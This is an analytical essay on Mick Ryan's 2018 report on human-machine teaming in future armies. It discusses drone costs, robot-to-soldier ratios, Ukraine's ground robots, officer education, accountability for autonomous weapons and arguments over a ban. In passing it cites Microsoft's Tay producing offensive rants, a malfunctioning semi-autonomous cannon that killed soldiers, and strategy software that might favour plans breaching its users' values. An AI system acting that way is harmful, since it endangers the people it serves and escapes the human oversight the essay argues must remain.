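# Mick Ryan's 2018 report "Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces"

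## What is the report, and why did Ryan want soldiers teamed with machines?

*Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018) is Mick Ryan's study of how armies might combine soldiers with robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and devices that raise human performance. Ryan was then a major general in the Australian Army and commander of the Australian Defence College, which educates the country's officers. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank in Washington, published the study and launched it at its offices on 25 April 2018. Ryan and Brigadier General Kevin Wulfhorst of the US Army's intelligence staff spoke at the launch.

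The study's best-known claim is that by the middle of the century, ground forces will employ tens of thousands of robots and AI will shape the decisions of human commanders. In its summary, CSBA calls this "a near certainty" and urges the United States and its allies to plan for it immediately, over the next five years and out to 2030. The number of robots is the less daring part of the prediction, since the US military already had more than 8,000 robots in Iraq in 2006, as Ryan noted elsewhere.

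Ryan had worked out his argument in public over the preceding months. In December 2017 The Strategy Bridge (2017), an online journal of strategy, published his essay *Building a Future*, which gave his reasons for teaming, in a series on automation in war called #WarBots. He followed it with *Integrating Humans and Machines*, on the forms teaming might take, and *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*, on the difficulties. On 1 March 2018 he spoke in Canberra at the Australian Army Research Centre's *Robosoldiers* (2018) seminar. The notice for that talk contains the mid-century prediction in almost the same words, along with an admission that "the future is impossible to predict", which CSBA's summary omits. In *Building a Future*, Ryan hoped to lay a foundation for detailed work on personnel, equipment, training, education, doctrine, sustainment and infrastructure, and CSBA's summary lists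 the same seven items, in the same order, when it describes the report's purpose.

### What the terms mean

Human-machine teaming means organising people and machines so that they work better together than either could alone. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 serving Australian officers about it. They found that armies in Australia, Britain and the United States broadly share this understanding of the term, though it still has no precise definition.

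Ryan divided teaming into three forms in *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a Defense One article published the same month as the report. Human-robot teaming pairs people with physical machines on the ground or in the air. Human-AI teaming pairs them with software that sorts information, plans or advises. Human augmentation increases a person's physical or mental capacity, mainly with worn or implanted devices.

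Armies call the machines robotic and autonomous systems, or RAS. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine performs a task without human input. A quadcopter that a soldier steers by hand has very little autonomy, while one that finds its own way to a target has much more.

### A change in war's character

Ryan expected human-machine teams to change only the character of war, not its nature, a distinction he borrowed from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*. War's nature stays the same in every age: it serves political ends, human beings wage it, and it is a contest of wills in which nobody has certainty. Its character is the way a particular age fights, which changes over time.

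The distinction matters in practice because an army that misjudges how robots change war could repeat Prussia's mistake of 1806. Clausewitz blamed Prussia's defeat that year on generals who used the oblique order, Frederick the Great's method of concentrating an army's strength against one flank, when Napoleon was already waging a new type of war. Ryan left later historians to decide whether robots would bring a "revolution in military affairs", because the historian Williamson Murray had observed that such revolutions become obvious only in retrospect.

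To explain why the change would come now, Ryan relied on Gill Pratt, a roboticist and former manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who foresaw a "Cambrian Explosion" in robotics. Cloud robotics lets each robot learn from the experience of all the others, and deep learning lets robots generalise from millions of examples. Both come largely from civilian industry, so military robots would be cheap and widely available, which would help a small army and its enemies equally. Much of Ryan's case depends on the assumption that robots will be cheap.

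### The seven propositions

Ryan gave his reasons as seven propositions, the first of which concerned national power. Population and economic strength have traditionally limited what a country can do in war. With enough robots and AI, he argued, a country with a small, elderly or declining population could generate much more mass (the quantity of combat power a force can bring to bear) than it usually could. He called the scenario speculative. It has a clear appeal for Australians because their army, as Neads and colleagues note, cannot sustain more than one brigade abroad. Breaking Defense, reporting on the launch, quoted the study's description of a battlegroup (a force built around a battalion, with other arms attached) that in 2030 might have 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots.

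Robots ease a shortage of soldiers only when a crew can run many of them, which is harder than it looks. In June 2022 Watling (2024), a British analyst of land warfare, travelled with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly one camera drone over Russian positions. Although the drone was autonomous, getting it into the air took a convoy of vehicles and eight people, who had to enter no-man's-land, set up a communications array and stay there for several hours.

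Ryan's next proposition was that lethal autonomous robots can reduce threats to soldiers. Most of what he wrote under it, however, concerns competition. He argued that armies will feel tempted to give machines more authority because opponents may do so first, and cited a Russian plan to draw 30% of combat power from remote-controlled and autonomous platforms by 2030. Neads and colleagues illustrate the safety argument more clearly by listing tasks where a machine can go ahead of the troops, such as clearing obstacles and detecting chemical or radiological hazards. They add that as machines replace people at the front, the few soldiers left there become more valuable, tactically and politically, and may face new risks for that reason.

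The proposition about swarms concerns ground that an army cannot cover with people. Enemies had learned to disperse and to give off fewer detectable signals. Ryan adopted an idea from Robert Scales, a writer on future warfare, who proposed saturating the area with small autonomous systems so that the enemy must move and expose himself as a target. This depends on machines that coordinate themselves, but in 2020 one Australian officer told Neads and colleagues that "everybody says that they are swarming but they are not".

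Under "preservation of the force", Ryan argued that cheap drones endanger costly equipment. He also reported that some roboticists think robots might be ethically preferable to human fighters. They reason that a robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it need not shoot first, and that fear does not affect its judgement. Ryan found it compelling that wider use of robots could reduce the number of people killed. But he concluded that humans would have to keep overseeing AI, citing the Wall Street "Flash Crash" of 2010 and Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that produced offensive rants in 2016, as examples of misbehaving algorithms. His demands on governments included limits on lethal machines.

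Ryan argued that augmentation can make military work safer, but his supporting discussion is mostly about making soldiers more capable, by means that include drugs and bionics, and offers little evidence on safety. His last argument was that adversaries would probably use all these technologies whatever Western armies did.

Not all seven propositions carried over into the report with equal weight. Citing pages 11 and 12, Neads and colleagues list its expected benefits as better individual and team performance, new operating concepts and greater national military power. These cover the propositions on power and, more generally, on swarms. Ryan's list in Defense One adds only reduced threats to humans. The report also keeps augmentation, though more as a form of teaming than a reason for it. Neither list includes costly equipment, ethical preference or adversaries, but Ryan did speak about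 adversaries at the launch.

### One helicopter or a million drones

Ryan's argument about costly equipment includes an arithmetic error from his December 2017 essay. He put the price of a high-quality quadcopter at roughly $1,000 and wrote that for the price of one high-end helicopter an army "might acquire one million drones". A million drones at that price would cost $1 billion. Ryan named no helicopter, and in the same paragraph he wrote only that helicopters "cost millions of dollars". If an expensive helicopter cost $50 million, to take an illustrative price, the same money would buy 50,000 drones, one-twentieth of the essay's figure.

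He then suggested that if prices kept falling, the million might become "closer to one billion". On a $50 million budget, each drone would have to cost five cents. Even on the $1 billion budget that his own figures imply, each would have to cost a dollar, which would hardly cover the price of a battery.

Fifty thousand drones is still a lot, but $1,000 was the price of a civilian quadcopter, and military buyers have often paid more. Much of the recent market is in first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles. DroneLife (2026) reported that the US Marine Corps, in a January 2026 market survey, asked for FPV drones at less than $4,000 each, excluding control equipment, goggles and chargers. An earlier analysis from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gave American prices of $6,000 to $58,000, twelve to one hundred times the cost of drones that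 Ukrainians assemble at home. That puts the Ukrainian drones at about $500 each. LUCAS, a larger American attack drone, costs $35,000, according to the Royal Australian Air Force.

| Drone | Price each | Number for $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian home-assembled FPV, from the Hoover Institution ratio | about $500 | about 100,000 |
| Ryan's quadcopter, 2017 | $1,000 | 50,000 |
| US Marine Corps price ceiling, from DroneLife | $4,000 | 12,500 |
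| US-made FPV, from the Hoover Institution | $6,000 to $58,000 | about 8,300 down to 860 |
| LUCAS, from the Royal Australian Air Force | $35,000 | about 1,430 |

The number of drones is also a poor measure of their effect. The Hoover analysis, using data from earlier wars, estimates that a hundred FPV drones or artillery shells inflict three casualties or fewer. At that rate, Ryan's corrected 50,000 drones would cause at most 1,500 casualties, and the 860 drones at the top American price would cause at most about 26. A helicopter can fly again the next day and can carry troops, which a $1,000 quadcopter cannot. Ryan conceded that his comparison was "simplistic" and ignored roles and capabilities.

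The point about vulnerability still holds, and it doesn't depend on having a million drones. Suppose an attacker sends LUCAS-type drones against $50 million helicopters. If one drone in 1,400 destroys a helicopter, the attacker has spent slightly less than the defender has lost. With $1,000 drones, the attacker would break even at one success in 50,000. Even at American prices, the attacker could lose many drones to jamming, bad weather and missed targets and still spend less than the defender loses.

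The argument is weaker for Ryan's other example, an amphibious task group attacked by "millions" of explosive drones. Two million drones at $1,000 each would cost $2 billion, and a hobby quadcopter lacks the range to threaten ships far out at sea. Drones with enough range cost more, so the attacker could buy fewer. Expensive platforms have become easier to destroy, as Ryan expected, but his numbers do not show that they are obsolete.

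### Do adversaries leave any choice?

Ryan's argument about adversaries also started from low prices. He pointed out that the Islamic State had used armed and unarmed unmanned vehicles on the ground and in the air in the fighting for Mosul, and that no legal or ethical framework had prevented it. He quoted the historian Ian Morris, who predicted that once robots that decide in nanoseconds start killing humans who decide in milliseconds, "there will be no more debate". Ryan wrote that armies would put AI into their weapons for fear that their enemies would.

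Allied armies were using similar language. The US Army said it was pursuing teaming "with urgency" because of what adversaries were developing, and a 2018 British concept note stated that "we are in a race with our adversaries". The Australian officers whom Neads and colleagues interviewed stressed this motive less.

Jai Galliott, a defence analyst at the University of New South Wales, had rejected the reasoning in 2017. Neads and colleagues quote him calling the idea that a semi-autonomous robot arms race is inevitable "a pernicious double negative". He argued that the idea serves to establish a present or future capability gap, which is then used to justify sacrificing people for the hurried adoption of new technology. His criticism applies directly to Ryan's wording. If every army adopts AI weapons out of fear that the others will, belief in a race helps produce it, and repeating that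 belief does not prove the race was inevitable. Galliott was not hostile to military robots, and he warned in an opinion piece for his university that attempts to define a complete ban on "killer robots" might hold back weapons of real value in limiting war's human cost.

The best reply drops the word "inevitable". An army has to prepare for weapons its enemies already have, however they got them, and the Islamic State did not build its drones in response to a Western robotics programme. Elinor Sloan, a scholar of military affairs, wrote in 2015 that a force without fully autonomous systems might be unable to compete if its enemy had them. That risk justifies experiments and defences against drones, but not matching every enemy system or cutting soldiers in advance.

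LUCAS doesn't fit either man's argument neatly. American engineers derived it from the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, so an adversary did build such a weapon first, as Ryan had warned. But the Americans could then copy the cheap design, so a late start in hardware seems less dangerous than talk of a race implies. Learning to use such weapons may take longer than copying them. Paul Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" more than an arms race. He said that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget and that the two countries are competing over whose military culture can absorb it.

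Ryan's timetable fits that view better than his talk of fear does. In Defense One, he called for about five years of research, experiment and planning, with the substantial decisions about the shape of the force made in the early 2020s. At the launch, Breaking Defense reported, he said that adversaries might deploy lethal systems quickly and "I appreciate that as a driver", but that Australia should not follow unless its people and their elected representatives agreed that such weapons were legal, ethical and effective.

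## What work would robots, AI and augmented soldiers do?

Ryan wanted machines to work throughout an army, including in schools, depots and headquarters far from the battlefield. He called this an "enterprise" approach and gave most of the detail in *Integrating Humans and Machines*, his January 2018 essay for The Strategy Bridge. The essay covers human-robot teaming, human-AI teaming and human augmentation in that order, and Ryan gives less evidence for each topic than for the one before it.

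### Robots

Armies have used remote-controlled machines for a century. Germany had remote-controlled boats in the First World War, and the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle filled with explosives, appeared in the Second. Ryan expected newer machines to take on "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work, a phrase he took from the historian Max Boot. His examples were vehicle maintenance, repair and basic movement tasks.

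Repairing a truck is much harder for a robot than carrying ammunition from one place to another, because the robot has to find the fault, reach it and work on parts that may be rusted or bent by a blast. Ryan also saw a use for robots in training schools, where they would make training more consistent and instructors could learn how best to divide tasks between people and machines.

In battle, each person might control a fleet of ground and air vehicles. Combat units would then need fewer people, and an army could move the rest to work that Ryan thought required humans. He listed human intelligence (information gathered from people), intelligence analysis, training and education, planning and, most importantly, command and leadership.

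### AI

Ryan argued for AI because sensors and communication links were producing more and more information, while people could absorb no more than before. He wrote in Defense One that humans were becoming the slowest element in decision-making. AI would sort the sensor data and show commanders what mattered, support tired planners, and automate routine resupply, network management and movement schedules. For example, resupply software could track each vehicle's fuel, predict when it would run short and schedule a delivery, leaving a person to handle the exceptions. Ryan also suggested using AI away from the battlefield for strategic analysis, logistics, talent management and personnel administration.

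Ryan conceded that faster decisions give an advantage only if the enemy lacks similar systems. If both sides have them, neither gains much and both have less time to check the software's output.

Ryan kept jobs such as planning and intelligence analysis for people, but he also wanted AI to support that work. AI could sort and propose while a person judges, though Ryan doubted that this division would last. He expected more and more functions to pass beyond human comprehension, so that armies might have to hand them to autonomous systems. He also cited a 2001 argument by Adams that machines may take over tactical warfare. Ryan concluded that people would still have a role in policy, strategy and campaigning. But most army commanders lead sections, platoons and companies, so if machines took over tactics, they would also take most of the command jobs he kept for people.

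Ryan has since become more specific about the limits on AI. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech from early 2025, he suggested that armies might "carve out" decisions on lethal force, life-saving medical care and crucial strategic matters, so that AI is never the final arbiter. One of his examples was Habsora, an Israeli AI tool that could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets in Gaza. He warned that there were unlikely to be enough people to validate them all. If each check took half an hour, 200 targets would take an analyst 100 hours.

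In *Chaos and Interregnum*, a 2026 interview with Technology and Security, Ryan said that in theory AI should extend human thinking by developing more courses of action or analysing them faster. He worried that people would instead "subcontract" their thinking to it and lose the skill, as they lose a language they don't practise. That would undermine his division of labour, because officers who can no longer plan would be poor judges of a machine's plans.

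### Augmentation

Ryan called augmentation "the ultimate expression of the human-machine revolution" and divided it into mechanical and implantable kinds. His main mechanical example was the exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears for extra strength and endurance. He named three American models: Lockheed Martin's HULC, Raytheon's XOS and the University of California's BLEEX. He expected armies to use exoskeletons at home as well as on operations. They may be more practical in a depot than on a battlefield, because batteries like the HULC's are easier to recharge in a warehouse than on a long patrol.

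Most of Ryan's examples of implants were medical, such as cochlear implants, which restore hearing, and pacemakers, which regulate the heart. Researchers had also learned to interpret brain waves well enough for simple thought-controlled movement, and DARPA had begun to examine ways of projecting a head-up display through the visual cortex. Ryan thought brain implants might eventually improve soldiers' recall and analysis, replace abilities lost to injury and perhaps help prevent post-traumatic stress disorder.

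Ryan wrote that since people already accept implants that prolong life, it is "not a big leap" to expect soldiers to accept implants that enhance them. The leap is bigger than he allowed, because a heart patient risks surgery to avoid dying, while a healthy soldier would be putting good health at risk and might also feel pressure from a superior officer to agree. In his next essay for The Strategy Bridge, Ryan did acknowledge a related problem, which is that nobody had yet shown that augmented and unaugmented soldiers would trust each other in the same team.

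Ryan supported his optimism about all three forms by citing technologies that were improving exponentially. Wireless capacity was doubling every nine months, and the resolution of brain scans every twelve. These figures measure how well machines transmit and capture data, so they are weak evidence about how long a battery lasts or how often a robot gets stuck in mud. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) listed power, propulsion and running gear among the things ground robots need to be feasible.

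### The battlegroup of 2030

The report's most concrete forecast is a 2030 battlegroup of 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots. Breaking Defense's *Allies Must Develop Own Robots, Not Just ‘Copy’ US* quotes the report's prediction that each soldier "might control a small fleet of ground and air systems" and puts the ratio at roughly ten robots per human.

Ten robots per soldier is the low end. If "several thousand" means 3,000 robots, each soldier would control 10 to 12. If it means 5,000, each would control 17 to 20. Both calculations assume that every soldier controls robots, including the medics, the mechanics and the commander. If only half of the soldiers do, each soldier in that half would control twice as many.

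| Robots in the battlegroup | Robots per controller if every soldier controls them | Robots per controller if half the soldiers do |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 to 12 | 20 to 24 |
| 5,000 | 17 to 20 | 33 to 40 |

Suppose each robot regularly needs one minute of its controller's attention. A soldier with 12 robots takes 12 minutes to attend to them all, so each robot has to work alone for 11 minutes at a time. With 20 robots, each has to work alone for 19 minutes. This schedule leaves the soldier no time to talk to anyone, take cover or fire a weapon. If he can spend only half his time on the robots, each of the 20 has to work alone for 39 minutes.

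The forecast therefore depends on a high degree of autonomy, because a soldier who steers robots by hand can drive only one at a time. Ryan cited a warning by the ethicists Lin, Bekey and Abney that robots may lose the effectiveness they were built for if soldiers must monitor each one's actions as they occur. But in the same essay he insisted that humans must remain responsible for what robots do. If a soldier checks an armed robot for one minute in every 20, he can answer for the orders he gave it, but it is much less clear that he can answer for what it did while he wasn't watching.

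An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that robots might supervise other robots, so that one person could control more of them. A soldier with 20 robots might then deal with only four lead machines, each directing four others. This would leave the soldier far less to monitor, but a lead machine's mistake could spread to its whole group before the soldier noticed.

Communications are another limit, because every robot that takes orders or sends back video needs a link, which an enemy can jam. Ryan wanted a secure network that would connect units in the field to one another and to support far behind them. Ukraine's ground drones use a cruder safeguard, falling back on pre-programmed instructions when the enemy jams them, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2026).

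The enemy can also attack the controllers. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank where Ryan is a fellow, describes how Russia's Rubicon drone units concentrate on attacking Ukrainian drone control centres, which Russia regards as Ukraine's tactical centre of gravity. A battlegroup with 250 soldiers and 3,000 robots would be very exposed to this tactic. If it lost 25 soldiers, 300 robots would have no controller until other soldiers, who would already have a dozen each, took them over.

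Maintaining the robots would also take soldiers' time. If each robot needs one hour of human work a week for charging, cleaning and repairs, which is probably an underestimate, 3,000 robots need 3,000 hours, or ten hours from each of 300 soldiers. With 5,000 robots and 250 soldiers, it is 20 hours each, half of an ordinary working week. Ryan hoped that robots would do much of this work themselves, but then the forecast depends on repair robots as well as fighting ones.

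### Why cognitive load could cancel the gain

Ryan recognised in both The Strategy Bridge and Defense One that robots might increase cognitive load, the mental demand of everything a person must handle at once. His example was an infantry soldier responsible for several air and ground vehicles while also working as part of a human team. He thought this would be demanding in normal circumstances and severe in combat.

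A robot strengthens a unit only if it adds more than the unit loses by having a soldier control it. The first robot may distract a soldier only a little. By the tenth, he may no longer notice the enemy, or a robot that has driven into a ditch, and an eleventh could make the unit weaker. The war in Ukraine has added another strain. DroneXL (2026), summarising an essay from West Point, reports that constant drone surveillance causes "anticipatory anxiety", a dread that persists even when no drone is in sight. A soldier in that state has less attention for controlling robots.

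Ryan argued that reducing soldiers' cognitive load must be a key objective of human-machine teaming, with matching changes to recruitment, training and education. AI is supposed to help by filtering the information that reaches soldiers. Human-AI teaming therefore has to work before human-robot teaming can grow to the size he forecast.

### What ratios have armies achieved?

The US Army's published figures are far below ten robots per soldier. Colonel Scott Shaw said that in some cases the army had a ratio of "two Soldiers to one robot" (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). He said the army was working toward one soldier controlling many robots, in the air and on the ground, from the same device.

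If each robot took two soldiers to control, Ryan's battlegroup could run only 125 to 150 robots, even with every soldier working as a controller. He forecasts 20 to 40 times that many.

Lacdan also described trials of robotic combat vehicles, which are remote-controlled scouts and escorts. In July 2024 a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles to run four robots and learned that it needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively. By September, at the National Training Center, it had three control vehicles for the same four robots, which raised the number of people per robot.

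Shaw's ratio dates from October 2024, and the army does not appear to have published a newer one. According to the West Point essay that DroneXL summarised in February 2026, one person can now run a whole drone swarm or several ground robots at once. That is a claim about what is possible, and an army would need to know how many robots one person can run, for how long and under how much jamming. People still operate several of the machines in the army's experimental platoon, including a robotic dog, by remote control, according to the U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration*.

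### Ukraine's robots

Ukraine has come closer to the number of robots Ryan imagined than to the ratio. StrategyPage puts Ukraine's 2026 production of ground combat drones at 50,000 or more, which is already on the scale the report forecast for mid-century, although many of the machines will not survive for long. The Hoover Institution reports that Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month in mid-2026.

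A typical ground robot costs about $24,000, so a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one conventional armoured infantry vehicle. Buying 3,000 would cost $72 million, about as much as 39 such vehicles. Ryan was right that an army could afford thousands of robots, but finding enough people to run them is harder.

Ryan was also right about movement tasks. According to the Hoover Institution, the Ukrainian machines started out as "basic supply mules" before they were used in combat. They now carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, and both sides have used ground vehicles as remote-controlled bombs. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi in Kharkiv oblast, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones. The ground vehicles were used to watch the enemy, clear mines and fire machine guns. Ryan considers it one of the war's more significant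 drone battles, but notes that the vehicles needed human operators.

Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine revealed in September 2026, was much larger. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps pushed back Russian forces around Lyman, in the east, and regained dozens of square miles. According to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026), ground robots penetrated enemy lines, disrupted the defences and cleared the way for infantry.

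### Do drones replace infantry or extend it?

In 2018 Ryan expected robots to reduce "significantly" the number of people in a unit. By 2026 his emphasis had changed, and he told Technology and Security that Ukraine was using more drones per person and that "you're not replacing people, you're extending human capacity". The CSIS analysis likewise argues that drones have complemented Ukraine's artillery, tanks, infantry, engineers and logisticians without replacing any of them. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, agrees that unmanned systems don't replace soldiers, though they change how many an army needs for a given task.

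Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, found that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, and that in many cases the country is replacing its infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters cover five to ten kilometres. Much of this is out of necessity, since analysts estimate that the army is short 300,000 people.

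Both accounts can be true at once, since a robot may replace the soldier in a trench while another soldier operates it from a cellar some way back. This puts fewer people in danger, but the army needs fewer soldiers only if each operator runs more than one robot.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, would go further than Ryan and replace armoured battalions with drone battalions. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, quotes him mocking Western armies that think innovation means giving 50 drones to an armoured battalion. Vivaldi supports Ryan's view more than Petraeus's, because infantry still followed the robots. In October 2026 Ryan defined "robotic ground combat" as the massed use of ground robots within combined arms manoeuvre, teamed with humans and traditional military hardware. He called Ukraine's version only the first generation, and wrote that things had changed "even faster than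 I anticipated".

Unit sizes have not followed his forecast. Ryan told Technology and Security that each frontline Ukrainian brigade he visits has one or two drone battalions, and that each battalion has one or two drone companies. Ukraine has had to find many soldiers to operate its robots.

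## What did Ryan say armies and governments must change?

Ryan wanted armies to reorganise before they bought robots in large numbers. In Defense One he proposed doing this in two stages. For about five years, force designers and strategic planners would monitor the technology, design new kinds of unit and experiment with them. From then until about 2030, they would decide, invest and shape the force. The decisions covered the size and form of the whole military, the balance between combat and non-combat jobs, and training.

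The stages overlap. Five years of experiments starting in April 2018 would have run until 2023, so armies would have had to make some of their early-2020s decisions before the experiments ended.

### Concepts before purchases

An operating concept describes how a force intends to fight. In The Strategy Bridge, Ryan echoed the analyst Ilachinski's complaint that armies fit unmanned systems into concepts built around people, and therefore around the limits of human performance. For example, a patrol gains very little from having a robot carry its packs if it still halts whenever the soldiers are tired. Ryan wanted armies to write concepts for mixed forces well before any major investment. Writing a concept before the machines exist means guessing what they will do, which is why his first stage relies so heavily on experiments.

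By the same reasoning, Ryan wanted armies to centrally design the secure network that would connect people and machines. The network has to serve the army, the other services and allied forces at once, even though it looks like a tactical matter.

Ryan also said people and machines would need common goals. He cited civil aviation, where many accidents involving automation happened because the crew and the flight computer were working toward different goals. The crew might be holding the glide slope to land while the computer was executing a go-around, a climb away for another attempt. He wanted better training for the people and machines that could better recognize what the people were trying to do.

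Careers would change too. Armies have most of their people in the lowest ranks, and Ryan expected robots to displace many of them. He did not say what should replace this career "triangle". Armies promote junior soldiers to sergeant, so cutting the junior ranks would leave fewer candidates. Suppose an army promotes one junior soldier in five. If it halves the number of junior soldiers but needs as many sergeants as before, it has to promote two in five and be much less selective.

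### What officers would have to learn

Ryan's most detailed advice is about officer education, which he ran for his country. In *Intellectual Preparation for Future War* (2018), which the website War on the Rocks published three months after the report, he argued that people at almost every rank would need basic literacy in AI. They would have to know what it is for, how to check its output and how to combine it with their own judgement. His reason was that AI is often a "black box", whose users can't see how it reached an answer.

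Ryan wrote that Western officer courses concentrated on three areas: security policy and strategy; joint warfighting; and command, leadership and ethics. He proposed a fourth, covering technology, its ethics, procurement and logistics. AI would do some of the teaching, through tutoring software, smarter simulated enemies and perhaps a "lifelong learning partner" that each recruit would receive on joining. He also expected experiments to reveal jobs that nobody had thought of, just as the job of tank crewman did not exist in 1913.

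The *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at the US Army's West Point academy, similarly calls for officers who understand "both the potential and the limits" of AI. A course can teach an officer that software makes mistakes, but finding the one bad recommendation among forty is harder because the officer must know the particular case and have time to look into it.

### What each ally should pay for

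According to Breaking Defense, the report recommended that each country invest in its own industry and universities so that allies would try several approaches to AI instead of copying one. These national programmes would contribute to a joint effort to monitor robotics, AI, data analytics and human augmentation, "potentially with the U.S. Army as the lead agency".

Ryan had reasons for this that were specific to Australia. The country sits "at the end of a very long line of industrial resupply", he said at the launch, and might need to expand its forces without waiting for American factories. It could build on the AI and robotics programmes at all eight of its major universities and on its mining companies' heavy use of robots. He also thought a smaller army with different responsibilities would come up with ideas that the US Army would not.

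Developing robots separately makes the coalition network harder to build. If five allies each design their own family of robots, they have to agree early on how the machines will exchange data and orders, or an Australian controller won't be able to take over an American robot. Monitoring the technology together would not produce that agreement.

### The risks Ryan saw

Ryan worried that robots would make it easier to go to war. He quoted the strategist Steven Metz, who wrote in 2014 that a future president would find it easier to deploy a mostly robotic unit and to keep it in the field. Metz thought this could help with deterrence, but could also tempt presidents into conflicts the United States might otherwise avoid. Ryan thought it might violate, or at least significantly alter, *jus ad bellum*, the principles on when a state may resort to force. One of his main arguments for robots is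 that they put fewer soldiers in danger, but this also removes one of the reasons governments hesitate to go to war.

Ryan also expected strain between armed forces and governments. A military with very fast autonomous weapons would have to assure its government that those weapons always remained subject to national policy. Software that advised on strategy would raise a similar problem. It does not get tired and might correct some human biases, but it might also be "comfortable" with strategies that breach its users' values. Ryan left policymakers and senior commanders to decide how much influence it should have.

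Rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, are hard to turn into code. Suppose a robot has orders to protect a convoy and not to fire near civilians, and someone in a crowd starts shooting at the convoy. A soldier would have to weigh the two orders on the spot, but a programmer has to rank them in advance, for this case and every other one. Ryan warned that contradictory instructions could make robots behave in unexpected ways.

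Ryan called trust perhaps the most important challenge. He looked to mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, but conceded that it did not fully solve the problem. A lieutenant can answer a commander's questions about a plan and face a court martial for abusing the commander's trust, but a robot can do neither in any useful sense.

Soldiers must also be able to trust that the machine won't kill them. Ryan wrote that a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in the South African army in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. He repeated a question from a 2008 study about whether an army should tell its soldiers when they face an unusual risk, such as working with a robot that may be defective. It seems that an army should at least warn them. But soldiers who are warned have consented only if they can refuse, and they usually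 can't refuse to work with their unit's equipment.

### Who answers for a learning machine?

Ryan asked who would be to blame if an autonomous robot killed someone unlawfully. The candidates he listed were the designers, the manufacturer, the procurement staff, the person supervising the robot, the commander in the field and the robot itself.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People ordinarily answer for a machine because they control what it does or could have foreseen it. A learning machine can change its own rules while it operates. Its designers did not write the new rules and its operator may not know them, so it seems unfair to blame either, and blaming the machine achieves nothing.

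Ryan cited Johnson, who wrote in 2014 that technological complexity alone does not create a gap in responsibility, and that whether one ever exists "depends on human choices". He also cited Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote in 2015 that people, rather than weapons, comply with the laws of war or break them. Ryan concluded that humans must remain responsible, "at least in the foreseeable future".

Johnson's reply is stronger. An army can decide that whoever releases an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, and can refuse to field any weapon that nobody will take responsibility for. Horowitz and Scharre describe the law accurately, but Matthias is worried about people who could not have known what their weapon would do. A commander punished for something she could neither predict nor prevent is a scapegoat, even if the punishment formally settles who is responsible.

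### Responsibility at machine speed

Three of Ryan's views are hard to combine. He thought that armies might have to delegate functions to machines "out of necessity", that people must remain responsible for what the machines do, and that deploying lethal systems is a political decision.

The three are compatible if people make their decisions early. A government could approve a type of weapon for certain targets, a commander could choose where and when it operates, and the machine could then act faster than anyone could follow. A ship's automatic missile defence works roughly like this. The captain decides what it may shoot at before switching it on, and at sea there is usually little else nearby that it could hit.

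Ryan seems to have expected people to move in this direction. He wrote in War on the Rocks that the speed of autonomous systems might force humans to operate "further up the chain of command". But this works only if the people at the top can roughly predict what the machine will do, and Ryan also expected that humans would be unable to understand more and more functions. People can't set sensible limits on functions they don't understand. For those functions, he would have had to give up either delegation to machines or human responsibility, and he did not say which.

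If an enemy fields faster weapons during a war, a parliament has little real choice about whether to match them. Ryan wanted this debate held in peacetime, because a crisis leaves little time for careful thought. He also did not want it left to engineers, and he called for better oversight than societies had managed for social media.

### The case for a ban

"I'm not an advocate of a ban," Ryan said at the launch. "I think that horse has bolted." He pointed to earlier failed attempts to restrict weapons. The Church banned the crossbow in 1139. The Hague conference of 1899 agreed to a five-year moratorium on offensive military uses of aircraft, which delegates declined to renew in 1907. Britain proposed banning submarines in 1922 and 1930, without success.

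These examples show that states rarely give up a weapon they expect to need, but Ryan chose only failed attempts. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Even the submarine example is mixed, because Ryan notes that states rejected a ban but agreed that a submarine could not attack a ship until the ship's crew and passengers were safe. That rule did not survive the Second World War, which supports his case more than the failed proposals do.

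Supporters of a ban have a moral argument that does not depend on whether a ban would succeed. As Ryan reported it, letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and people have a "right not to be killed by a machine". Landmines and artillery shells don't consider their victims either, but somebody chooses where to fire a shell, and many countries have banned anti-personnel mines partly because the mines can't tell a soldier from a child.

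The responsibility gap is a second argument for a ban. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's killings, an army should not use it, however well it works. If each side could check that the others were complying, a ban would also ease the fear of falling behind, which Ryan thought was pushing armies to arm their AI.

A total ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. This is a better objection to a total ban than the claim that it is too late for one. It has less force against a narrower rule, such as one that forbids machines to select human targets but allows them to shoot down missiles. Such a rule would still be hard to verify, but an army that broke it would be breaking a law, and its own officers would know that. Ryan wanted limits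 on lethal machines and had no obvious reason to reject such a rule.

### Maven and the school at Minab

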